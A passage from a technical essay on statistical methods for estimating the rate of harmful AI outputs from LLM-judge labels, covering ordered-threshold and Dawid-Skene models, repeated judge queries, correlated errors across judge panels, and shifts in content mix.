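The comparison does not show how much ordered thresholds help on their own. Without its special prior, the latent-scale model had correlations of 0.551 on SummEval and 0.697 on Topical-Chat, almost the same as Dawid-Skene's. Ahn also stopped the Dawid-Skene algorithm after ten rounds, which may have been too early. In the earlier example with three judges, ten rounds gave an estimated harm rate of 12% when the true rate was 10%. A hierarchical or Bayesian version of Dawid-Skene might also have done better on the small sets.

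More importantly for harm rates, Ahn tested only the scores of individual items and never estimated the share of items in a category. The results support using ordered thresholds to score items when data are scarce, but they don't show that either method correctly estimates the rate of a rare category.

### Which model suits which judge?

The ordered model should do better than the free matrix when there are few outputs and the judge uses every label, has orderly thresholds and rarely errs by more than one level. Its smaller number of parameters matters because most severity datasets, even large ones, have few severe outputs. The free matrix should do better when the judge skips a label or confuses particular categories, provided those categories have enough outputs to estimate the errors.

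The ordered model can fail badly when a judge has a blind spot. In the earlier example, 0.1% of outputs are severe and two judges have the same thresholds and independent noise. Suppose the first judge also labels 20% of severe outputs "none" because it doesn't recognize certain code words that the second judge recognizes. Among 100,000 outputs, about 14 severe ones would get "none" from the first judge and "severe" from the second. Ordinary noise would produce the same pair of labels for only about five other outputs, so roughly 70% of the outputs with this pair would be severe.

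An ordered model with the original thresholds and noise would give these outputs less than a 0.1% chance of being severe. It would classify each one as probably mild, with one judge rating it too high and the other too low. A free matrix has an entry for severe outputs that a judge labels "none", so it can represent the blind spot. But identifying its error rates would require a third judge, and the estimate for this entry would rest on about 20 mistakes in 100,000 outputs.

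The simplest check for deciding between the models is to count how often each judge uses each label. An analyst can then check whether any middle label is redundant by fitting a Rasch model without forcing its thresholds into order. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a Rasch model to 17 small open-weight judges and confirmed that the judges used all five labels. But their software forced the thresholds into order, so it could not have revealed disorder.

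Two standard statistics, infit and outfit, compare a judge's squared errors with the size the model predicts. Both are 1 when the labels vary as much as expected. High values indicate erratic labels, and low values indicate overly predictable ones. Cong and colleagues flagged judges outside the range from 0.5 to 1.5. In the essay audit, infit ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, partly because each judge's five scores for an essay were more correlated than the model allowed. The audit therefore checked its findings about strictness against simple averages.

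A model can fit well on average but poorly on particular questions. The residuals in Cong and colleagues' model had a standard deviation of 1.03, close to the ideal of 1. Yet the LLMs' ratings of factual consistency were unusually far from the model's predictions for 75% of summaries, compared with 35% for coherence. Adding a separate adjustment for each judge and question, as Sachdeva and Boudol did, can reveal such differences.

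For harm rates, the most useful check compares how often each combination of labels occurs with how often the model predicts it. If one judge labels outputs "none" and another labels them "severe" more often than predicted, that would suggest a blind spot. The analyst can also fit both models to most of the outputs and see which better predicts the labels on the rest. Harmless outputs will dominate any overall score, so the analyst should repeat the comparison on outputs that at least one judge labeled severe. If human labels are available, the estimated severity should rise from each human category to the next. It did not in some of Choi and colleagues' image tasks.

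## Does asking the same LLM judge several times help?

Running several different judges takes work, so evaluators often ask one judge about the same output several times. An LLM's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Evaluators then take the majority verdict, or analyze the answers as if they came from separate raters. Repetition reduces the effect of a judge's random mistakes, but it can't correct mistakes the judge makes every time.

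*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) counts five runs of the same LLM as five raters and takes their agreement as evidence that the labels are reliable. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses majority vote to strengthen the judge, and explicitly treats the judge's calls as independent because each one starts in a fresh context window. A fresh window stops one answer from influencing the next, but a judge that mislabels an output once can easily mislabel it again.

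### Random mistakes and repeated mistakes

Consider again the judge that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If these rates apply to every output independently each time the judge is asked, a majority vote over three answers would cut the false-flag rate to 0.12% and raise the sensitivity to 97%. At a harm rate of 1%, the share of outputs flagged would fall from 2.88% to 1.09%, close to the true rate.

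But the judge may make the same errors every time, flagging the same 2% of harmless outputs and missing the same 10% of harmful ones. Voting would then leave the raw rate at 2.88%. You can't tell the two cases apart from one round of labels.

Real judges fall in between. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge on one chatbot benchmark, but it gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases, so there is some noise to remove. Peng, Qi and colleagues found in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) that voting improved accuracy for the six judges they tested, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. The judges made the remaining errors consistently.

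### Why three independent answers would be enough

If the answers were independent, they could do more than remove noise. They could reveal the harm rate without any human labels. Suppose a judge answers N times about each output, and k of the answers are flags. The probability of k flags is

P(k) = C(N, k) · [π·Seᵏ(1 − Se)ᴺ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)ᵏSpᴺ⁻ᵏ]

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are flags. The formula is a mixture of two binomial distributions, one for harmful outputs and one for harmless ones. It is the Dawid-Skene model with identical raters, so there are three unknowns instead of seven. Three answers can produce zero, one, two or three flags, which gives three free frequencies for the three unknowns, whereas two answers give only two free frequencies. As with Dawid-Skene, the analyst must also assume that J is positive.

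Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *From Stochasticity to Signal*, proposed a Bayesian version of this model and suggested that repeated answers could replace human-checked labels. They simulated five answers about each of 1,000 customer service calls, with a false-positive rate of 15% and a false-negative rate of 10%. The model estimated these rates at 15.9% and 10.5%. But the simulated answers were independent, as the model assumes. In a 2026 revision, they tested that assumption on real judges, and it failed for every LLM and prompt.

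### What ten answers are worth

Zhang and Martinez ran the test on VerifyBench, a benchmark in which a judge decides whether a response to a question is correct. They took 150 items from a balanced set, where about half of the responses are correct, and 100 from a harder set, where 24% of the sampled responses were correct. Seven open-weight models judged every item ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments. Two of the prompts included the correct answer and the third did not.

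They then measured ρ, the correlation between two answers about the same item. They calculated it separately for correct and incorrect responses and then combined the results, because an accurate judge's answers agree just by being right. On the balanced set, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across models and prompts, whereas it would be zero if the answers were independent.

To see what this does to the evidence, suppose a judge flags a share p of the outputs in one true category. A single answer has a variance of p(1 − p). The sum of N answers has N of these variances plus N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ·p(1 − p). Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average answer:

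Var = [p(1 − p)/N] · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The second bracket, called the design effect, is the factor by which the correlation inflates the variance. N answers therefore reduce the variance only as much as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers would. As N grows, this equivalent number rises toward a limit of 1/ρ.

| Correlation | Worth of 3 answers | Worth of 10 answers | Worth of 100 answers | Ceiling |
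| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.93 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.08 |

On the balanced set, ten answers were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

The formula may also explain why researchers disagree about how many answers to collect. A judge with a correlation of 0.7 gets within 10% of its ceiling after four answers, while one with a correlation of 0.3 needs 21. Peng and colleagues saw little improvement after three to five answers, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) puts the point of diminishing returns at about 20.

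These correlations come from judging whether answers were right or wrong, and judges may be more or less consistent when they grade harm. The largest of the seven models had 32 billion parameters, and Zhang and Martinez disabled reasoning where they could. Leading judges are much more capable and often reason before answering. Zhang and Martinez do not claim that their numbers apply to other tasks or to proprietary models.

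*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from stronger judges grading harmful behavior. It describes an Anthropic tool that scores conversations from 1 to 10 for behaviors such as sabotage. Each judge scored each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude judges almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied much more. On 40 other transcripts labeled by people, the two best judges, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.75 with the human scores. If a judge gives the same score every time, its disagreements with people don't come from random variation in its scores, so asking again won't remove them.

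### How consistency passes for accuracy

Under the binomial model, a judge that makes many mistakes must often give conflicting answers to the same question. So if the judge's answers rarely conflict, the model estimates a low error rate.

In the extreme case, the judge always gives the same output the same label. At a true harm rate of 1%, the example judge would then flag 2.88% of outputs every time and never flag the rest. The binomial model fits these counts perfectly with a harm rate of 2.88% and a sensitivity and specificity of 100%, so its estimate is the uncorrected raw rate.

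A correlation of 0.5 is almost as damaging. The table below shows three answers from a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, at a true harm rate of 10%. (The correlated answers follow the beta distribution described in the next part.)

| | Independent answers | Correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer is a flag | 17% | 17% |
| Two answers are both flags | 7.3% | 12.2% |
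| All three answers are flags | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| Binomial estimate of harm rate | 10% | 16.9% |
| Binomial estimate of sensitivity | 80% | 84% |
| Binomial estimate of specificity | 90% | 97% |

When the judge's answers are correlated, the "corrected" harm rate is almost exactly the raw rate, because the correction model counts most of the repeated false flags as real harm.

Zhang and Martinez found the same problem in their data. They fitted the binomial model in 42 settings, covering seven models, three prompts and two sets of items, and compared its estimates with the error rates calculated from human labels. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong responses that a judge accepts, missed the human-label value in all 42 settings. The model also underestimated the judge's total error, the sum of its two error rates, in every setting. The intervals were misplaced,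 and they were also too narrow because the model counted ten answers as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Choosing the most consistent judge doesn't solve the problem either, because it may agree less with people than a less consistent judge does. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B had an exact consistency of 97.3% over three evaluations, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but its ratings agreed less with people's. Both are small, old models.

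### Allowing some outputs to be harder than others

To account for the correlation, Zhang and Martinez give each output its own probability of being flagged. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with one mean for harmful outputs (the judge's sensitivity) and another for harmless outputs (the false-flag rate). The variance around each mean μ is ρ·μ(1 − μ), where ρ is the correlation. The answers about an output are independent given its probability.

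The result is a beta-binomial latent class model. When ρ is zero, every output in a category has the same probability and the model reduces to the binomial one. When ρ is close to one, the judge flags almost every output either always or never.

This model has four unknowns, so it needs at least four answers per output. But four are not always enough. Zhang and Martinez give an example in which two very different explanations produce exactly the same counts:

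- The true rate is 50%, the correlation is 0.50, the sensitivity is 90% and the false-flag rate is 15%.
- The true rate is 25%, the correlation is 0.71, the sensitivity is 95% and the false-flag rate is 38%.

A fifth answer distinguishes them. The researchers proved that five answers identify the model for almost every combination of values.

On the balanced set, the model's 95% intervals contained the true share of correct responses, the counterpart of the harm rate, in 19 of 21 settings. They did equally well for the false acceptance rate. These results are much better than the binomial model's, but the intervals may be too wide to be useful. In a later experiment with these data, the intervals for the rate averaged 63 percentage points wide when the model had no human labels.

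Simulations also show that the model removes only part of the bias when the correlation is high. In the table below, the judge's two true error rates add up to 25%, and it rates each item ten times.

| Correlation | Binomial estimate | Beta-binomial estimate | Beta-binomial intervals that contain 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24.8% | 24.8% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 22.9% | 25.4% | 95% |
| 0.50 | 16.3% | 23.4% | 88% |
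| 0.75 | 8.2% | 15.0% | 56% |
| 0.90 | 3.3% | 6.3% | 36% |

Collecting 20 answers instead of 10 barely changed the bias at the two highest correlations. As the correlation approaches one, every output gets either no flags or all flags, and the counts contain no information beyond the raw rate. Some of the real judges had correlations in this range.

The first version of the paper suggested another remedy, asking the judge how difficult each item is and letting its error rates depend on the answer. This helped little in the later test. The judges rated almost every item as easy, and their ratings accounted for 0% to 35% of the extra variation.

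### The model still depends on an assumption

The beta-binomial model can estimate the harm rate only because it assumes a particular shape for the variation between outputs. Suppose 1% of outputs are harmful and the judge flags them 95% of the time. Another 2% are harmless, but the judge also flags them 95% of the time. It flags everything else 1% of the time. The counts then form two groups, with many flags for 3% of outputs and few for the other 97%. Both models would fit these counts perfectly with a harm rate of 3%, three times the true rate, and the beta-binomial model would estimate a correlation of zero. Even a thousand answers per output would not reveal the mistake, because repetition measures how often the judge flags an output, not whether the output is harmful.

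Repeated answers don't narrow down the harm rate without an assumption about how they depend on one another. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that any rate from 0% to 100% fits any set of flag counts, since the counts could have the same distribution among harmful and harmless outputs. Assuming that harmful outputs receive at least as many flags as harmless ones doesn't help, because the two distributions could still be the same.

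Outside information about the judge's accuracy does narrow the range. If checked labels show that the judge's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity is at least b, and p is the average share of answers that are flags, then

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ π ≤ p/a

With a raw rate of 2.88%, a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 98%, the harm rate must be between 0.9% and 3.2%. These limits hold no matter how strongly the answers are correlated, but repeated answers can sometimes tighten them. For example, if the judge flags the same 2% of outputs in all ten answers, and checked labels show that at least 80% of those outputs are harmful, the harm rate must be at least 1.6%. Repetition only picks out a more reliable group of flags, so this inference still depends on the checked labels.

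### When a few human labels are worth more

The beta-binomial model also needs a judge that separates the two categories well. Zhang and Martinez found that the model's classification of individual items got markedly worse when J was below about 0.5 and was unreliable below about 0.2. J was zero or negative in seven settings, all on the harder set with the correct answer withheld. The model assumes that J is positive, so in those settings it ranked items in the wrong order, and its intervals never contained either of the judge's error rates.

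They then gave the model the true labels for some of the items. Where J was positive, labeling 10% of the items cut the average error in the estimated rate from 12.2 percentage points to 2.7. But they chose the labeled items so that correct and incorrect responses appeared in nearly the same proportions as in the whole set, which means those labels alone were enough to estimate the rate closely. An evaluator who doesn't yet know which outputs are harmful can't choose a sample this way.

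A separate simulation avoided this advantage by labeling 50 of 500 items at random. The true rate was 30%, the correlation was 0.5, and the judge assessed each item ten times. The table gives the root mean squared error of each estimate in percentage points.

| Information used | J = 0.75 | J = 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 judge answers | 8.3 | 31.8 |
| 50 human labels | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Both | 3.7 | 6.4 |

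Combining the better judge's answers with the labels roughly halved the error of using either alone, but 5,000 answers from the weaker judge added almost nothing to 50 labels. The answers in this test followed the model's assumptions, so results could be worse in real use.

The simulation's true harm rate of 30% also makes the labels look more useful than they would be for a rare harm. At a harm rate of 1%, about 60% of random samples of 50 outputs would contain no harmful output, and so would provide no direct evidence of the judge's sensitivity. The labels could still reveal a high false-flag rate. Evaluators would learn more by checking additional outputs than by asking the judge about the same ones again.

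## Does a panel of different LLM judges supply independent evidence?

Different LLM judges supply only partly independent evidence, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. A panel of nine or ten judges often carries about as much information as two to four independent ones. This affects harm-rate estimates because Dawid-Skene and the latent-scale models both infer the judges' accuracy from how often they agree, so shared mistakes make the judges look more accurate than they are.

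### What shared errors do to the estimates

In the earlier example with three judges, 10% of outputs were harmful, and each judge had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. An output with three flags had a 0.98 probability of being harmful. If the three judges were copies of one another, three flags would mean no more than one, and the probability would be

(0.1 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.47

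Real judges share only some of their errors. Suppose 1% of outputs are harmful and three judges each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Their misses are independent, but some of their false flags fall on the same harmless outputs. The raw rate is 2.88% in every row below.

| False flags that all three judges share | All three judges flag | Dawid-Skene estimate of the harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
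| None | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Half | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| All | 2.7% | 3.0% |

When the judges share half of their false flags, the estimated harm rate is twice the true rate. The model gives an output with three flags a probability of harm close to 1, although 58% of such outputs are harmless. The model also fits the labels perfectly, so the error can't be detected from the labels alone.

Shared misses lower the estimate, but when harm is rare they shift it less than shared false positives do. If all three judges miss the same 10% of harmful outputs, those outputs look harmless and the estimate falls from 1% to about 0.9%.

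The latent-scale model has the same weakness. In the earlier example, two raters each had a noise variance of 0.25, their perceptions had a correlation of 0.80, and the model corrected a raw severe rate of 0.29% to the true 0.10%. Suppose 0.15 of that 0.25 is noise that both raters share. The correlation rises to 1.15/1.25 = 0.92, so the analyst infers a noise variance of only 0.09. The corrected severe rate is then 0.20%, twice the true rate.

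### How many errors do real judges share?

The most detailed measurement is in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one implies the other. The pairs came from three datasets, each with 1,000 items that 100 people had labeled. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of those people.

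The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39 on the main dataset. The formula from the last section, with judges in place of repeated answers, gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48. All nine judges chose the same label on 319 items of the main dataset, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

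Using models from different companies reduced the correlation between judges only slightly. The average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average to 0.46.

Ambiguous items explain little of this result. They can make models err together, because models that share a defensible reading most people rejected are all counted as wrong. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. On RewardBench, a benchmark in which judges pick the better of two responses, it was worth 2.0.

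Newer models appear to be more accurate but more alike in their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of about 0.2 on a larger sample and provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

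This doesn't make the weaker panel better, because the number of effective votes measures how much the judges add to one another, not how accurate each one is. Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56, are both wrong on about 5% of items. When the small models compared the two responses directly, they were wrong 34% of the time with an error correlation of 0.20, so two of them would both be wrong on about 16%.

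The safety data in the same study are less encouraging. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset, the three leading models agreed with the reference labels only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Disputed labels may explain some of this.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

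Shared errors also make confidence intervals too narrow when each judge's vote is counted as a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of responses using ten judges and 100 items. The difference was statistically significant when they treated the 1,000 votes as separate observations, but not when they treated each item as one observation. The two methods disagreed in this way in 28% of resampled comparisons on one category of RewardBench, but in at most 2% on two others. The sample size for a confidence interval should be the number of outputs, regardless of how many judges rate them.

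None of these studies measured the correlation between judges separately for harmless and harmful outputs in a population where harm is rare, which is the most important input to a harm-rate model.

### Models that allow shared errors

Statisticians have several ways to drop the independence assumption. One is to give each output a hidden trait that affects all the judges at once. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, write the probability that test j detects a true case i as

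Seᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + exp(−(αⱼ + βⱼsᵢ)))

The trait sᵢ, which statisticians call a random effect, follows a standard normal distribution. It might represent how openly a harmful output states its purpose. The number αⱼ sets the judge's median sensitivity, and βⱼ sets how strongly the trait affects that sensitivity. If every βⱼ is zero, the errors are independent. With a median sensitivity of 65% and a βⱼ of 1, the middle half of cases have sensitivities between 48% and 78%. A second trait can make specificity vary in the same way.

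An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, links the judges directly. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give the probability of a set of labels, for outputs in true category y, as

P(labels | y) ∝ exp(Σⱼ hⱼxⱼ + Σⱼ<ₖ Wⱼₖxⱼxₖ)

Here xⱼ is 1 if judge j flags the output and 0 if it doesn't. The number hⱼ describes how readily judge j flags, and Wⱼₖ describes how strongly judges j and k tend to flag together. If Wⱼₖ is 2 and the other labels stay the same, judge j's odds of flagging are about 7.4 (e²) times as high when judge k flags as when it doesn't. Setting every Wⱼₖ to zero gives the two-category Dawid-Skene model.

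If the links between judges are the same for harmful and harmless outputs, the best way to classify an output is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for redundant judges. If the links differ, the pattern of agreement is also evidence about whether the output is harmful. The Ising and random-effect models are closely related, because Wⱼₖ is approximately βⱼβₖ when the shared trait has a weak effect.

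Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to identify what the judges are responding to. Their model assumes that scores depend on true quality and on confounders, which are other features that sway several judges, such as length. It starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the scores and splits it into two parts:

Θ = S − L

S contains direct links between particular judges, most of them zero, and L contains the influence of a few hidden factors on many judges. One version, CARE-SVD, treats the strongest factor in L as quality and uses it to weight the judges. The other, CARE-Tensor, divides the judges into three groups that should be independent once quality and the confounder are known. It then estimates how each group scores each combination of quality and confounder, and how common each combination is.

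The table compares the accuracy of individual labels. Balasubramanian and colleagues used six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, while Zhao and colleagues used 11 to 20 small models.

| Task | Assuming independence | Allowing shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does a passage answer a question? | 82% | 90% (Ising) |
| Is a comment toxic? (Jigsaw) | 72% | 79% (Ising) |
| Is a summary correct? | 61% | 68% (Ising) |
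| Is a comment toxic? (CivilComments) | 73.5% | 74.9% (CARE-Tensor) |
| Which response is safer? (PKU-Safer) | 54.8% | 73.1% (CARE-Tensor) |
| Which summary is better? | 70.5% | 81.4% (CARE-Tensor) |

CARE-Tensor beat Dawid-Skene by 1 to 23 percentage points on all six datasets where Zhao and colleagues compared them, but these gains are harder to interpret than they look. Dawid-Skene did unusually badly on PKU-Safer, where simply averaging the scores gave 71.7% and MACE, an older method that also assumes independence, reached 73.5%, slightly more than CARE. GLAD, an older model that gives each item its own difficulty, beat Dawid-Skene on four of the six datasets. CARE-SVD did better than CARE-Tensor on CivilComments (77.8%) but worse than Dawid-Skene on two other datasets, so an evaluator without reference labels would not know which version of CARE to choose.

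Kohli is more pessimistic and found that Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset. Kohli argues that no weighting scheme could do much better, but didn't test an Ising model or CARE. The main comparisons for those two methods leave out the best single judge, so it is still unclear whether modeling shared errors makes a panel better than its best member.

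CARE also assumes that quality causes more shared variation in the scores than any confounder does, which can fail when harm is rare. Suppose harm raises scores by five points but affects only 0.1% of outputs, while length raises them by half a point and affects half of all outputs. Harm then adds 0.001 × 0.999 × 25 = 0.025 to the variance, and length adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the strongest factor would probably be length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify the right factor when this assumption is in doubt.

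### Why adding judges may not help

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a method that assumes judges err independently can keep making the same mistakes no matter how many judges vote, even if every judge does better than chance and the method is given each judge's exact error rates.

The following case meets the theorem's conditions. Of 1,000 judges, about 300 flag each harmless output. The judges tend to agree on harmful outputs. About 900 flag each output in 70% of cases, but only about 100 do in the other 30%, perhaps because those outputs use a disguise that fools most models. Each judge has a sensitivity of 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66% and a specificity of 70%.

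A method that assumes independence predicts about 660 flags on a harmful output and 300 on a harmless one, so it classifies an output with 100 flags as harmless with near certainty. It therefore misses 30% of harmful outputs, and even a million judges would not change that. A method that accounts for herding among the judges would classify every output correctly, because harmless outputs never get as few as 100 flags.

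The example is artificial, since few real outputs would look more harmful the fewer judges flagged them. But it shows that correlation can contain information that a count of independent votes would miss.

### Better labels do not guarantee better rates

The theorem concerns labeling, and its effect on a harm rate estimate depends on where the error rates come from. Suppose 10% of outputs are harmful in the herd example. Counting the outputs that the independence-based method labels harmful gives 7%. Adding up the method's probabilities of harm, which worked when errors were independent, also gives 7% because those probabilities are wrong.

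The simple correction from checked labels still works. The average judge flags 0.1 × 66% + 0.9 × 30% = 33.6% of outputs, and (0.336 + 0.70 − 1)/0.36 gives the true rate of 10%. Shared errors widen the correction's interval but can't bias it, because the raw rate depends on how often each judge errs, not on whether the judges err on the same outputs. Shared errors do cause bias when an analyst uses agreement between judges to estimate their error rates or to decide which outputs are harmful.

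Judge studies rarely test how accurately a panel estimates harm rates. The results for the Ising models and CARE measure the accuracy of labels or scores, and the Jigsaw sample, unlike ordinary traffic, contained equal numbers of comments from four bands of toxicity. CARE-Tensor does estimate category shares, and Zhao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge on the true values if the model is right. But the number of outputs their guarantee requires is proportional to one over the square of the smallest share. If that share falls from 10% to 0.1%, the guarantee requires 10,000 times as many outputs, other things being equal.

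### What medical testing shows about rates

Medical statisticians have studied this problem for longer, because several tests for a disease often detect the same antibody or miss the same mild cases. The statisticians also report how well the statistical models estimate prevalence.

In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, two of which made related errors on people with the disease. They analysed 504,000 data sets with a model that assumed the tests' errors were independent. The model tended to underestimate prevalence and to overestimate the sensitivity of the two related tests, by a median of 9 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for those sensitivities contained the true values about 18% of the time. With 5,000 people per data set, the figure was only about 5%, because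 more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong values.

The usual checks, which compare the observed agreement between each pair of tests with the agreement the model predicts, were unreliable. Across all the data sets, they flagged the related pair only 10–12% of the time and the two unrelated tests 50–65% of the time.

This happens because the model adjusts its error rates to fit the pair that agrees most. In one setting, the related tests agreed on 87% of people and the model predicted 86%, so it appeared to fit that pair well. But it achieved that fit by lowering its predicted agreement for the other two tests to 79%, when the true figure was 82%. An evaluator who ran the same check on a panel of LLM judges could easily blame the wrong judges.

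In these simulations, the bias was larger at a disease prevalence of 50% than at 20%, because the related errors affected only people with the disease, so there were more of them when it was common. Rare harm is closer to the opposite case, in which the important shared errors are false flags on harmless outputs. The checks were weaker at the lower prevalence, where the best of them detected a problem in 66% of data sets, compared with 82% at the higher prevalence. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, also report that models fitted poorly when infections with a parasitic worm were uncommon, and recommend verifying some patients' true status in such settings.

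Assuming that tests are independent can still be better than treating one of them as perfect. Keddie and colleagues compared the two approaches on five simulated tests, four of them related. The analysis that treated the fifth test as perfect underestimated the specificity of the other four by 10–20 percentage points, and its 95% intervals for those specificities never contained the true value. The independence model's intervals for the same specificities contained the true value about 95% of the time, but its intervals for the fifth test's specificity did so as little as 8% of the time.

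The same reply applies to harm rates, within limits. In the table at the start of this section, one judge's raw rate would be 2.88% when the true rate is 1%. Dawid-Skene gives 2.0% if the judges share half of their false flags, which is clearly better, but 3.0% if they share them all, which is slightly worse.

Modeling the dependence improves the estimate further when the analyst knows its structure. In *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) tested a model with the same pairwise links as an Ising model on simulated data based on four diseases. When the researchers specified which tests were related, the model generally had less bias than the independence model. It still underestimated a prevalence of roughly 25% by 4 to 5 percentage points in two scenarios based on childhood tuberculosis with 2,000 patients.

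When the model had to estimate which tests were related, it did well if the related errors occurred only in people with the disease. If they could occur in people with and without it, 22% of the runs failed to converge, and about half failed with the largest samples. LLM judges probably share errors on both harmful and harmless outputs, as in the second case.

The independence model was accurate in the HIV scenarios even though two of the tests were related. The other two each detected over 99% of infections, so their agreement was enough to determine the prevalence. A panel of judges would also benefit from members that are highly accurate and whose errors are unrelated, but such judges are hard to find. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the small open-weight judges had the errors least related to those of the leading models, with a correlation of 0.07, but they were right only 66% of the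 time.

### Different explanations for the same labels

Adding links between judges to the model adds unknowns. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, point out that the data may then contain too little information for a unique estimate. Three judges supply seven free frequencies, but an Ising model with separate links for harmful and harmless outputs has 13 unknowns. It takes at least five judges to have as many frequencies as unknowns, with 31 of each.

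Even then, we may not be able to tell from the labels which kind of dependence is present. Koukounari and colleagues review research associated with Albert and Dodd, who published a warning about these models in 2004. This research compared random-effect models, in which cases vary smoothly in difficulty, with models in which every test classifies some people correctly and makes independent errors on the rest. The two kinds of model gave substantially different estimates of prevalence, but with ten or fewer tests it was usually very difficult to tell which fitted better.

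More judges would help to distinguish those two models, but their labels can't show whether a group of outputs is harmful. If 100 judges behaved like the three that shared half of their false flags, their labels would reveal three groups. All the judges would flag 0.99% of outputs, about 90 would flag another 1%, and hardly any would flag the rest. In this example, the outputs with about 90 flags are harmful, and those with 100 are harmless outputs that every judge wrongly flags. But the labels would fit equally well if only the outputs with 100 flags were harmful, or if both groups were, so the harm rate could be 0.99%, 1% or 1.99%. People could find out which by checking a few dozen outputs from each group.

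## What happens when a judge's errors depend on the content it grades?

A judge's sensitivity and specificity are averages over many kinds of content. If the target data has a different mix of content from the calibration sample, these averages change and the corrected harm rate is wrong. Methods that rely on agreement between judges also fail if every judge reacts to the same surface feature, such as violent language. They then estimate how common that feature is rather than the harm rate, and the mistake isn't visible in the labels.

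### A change in content that looks like a change in harm

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful outputs of every kind. Its specificity is 99% on ordinary text but only 90% on violent fiction, where it often misclassifies stories as threats. The true harm rate is 1% in both.

| | Share of calibration sample | Share of target | Specificity | Raw rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 90% | 70% | 99% | 1.89% |
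| Violent fiction | 10% | 30% | 90% | 10.8% |
| **All calibration outputs** | | | 98.1% | 2.78% |
| **All target outputs** | | | 96.3% | 4.56% |

The evaluator measures a specificity of 98.1% on the calibration sample and applies it to the target:

(0.0456 + 0.981 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.981 − 1) = 3.0%

The "corrected" rate is three times the true rate. With 20,000 harmless calibration outputs and 100,000 target outputs, the 95% interval would run from about 2.8% to 3.3%. If the target contained no fiction, the corrected rate would be almost zero. The corrected rate could therefore rise from almost zero to about 3% because users started asking for more fiction, even if the system's true harm rate stayed constant.

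Fiedler derives a general formula for this bias:

bias = [π·ΔSe − (1 − π)·ΔSp]/J

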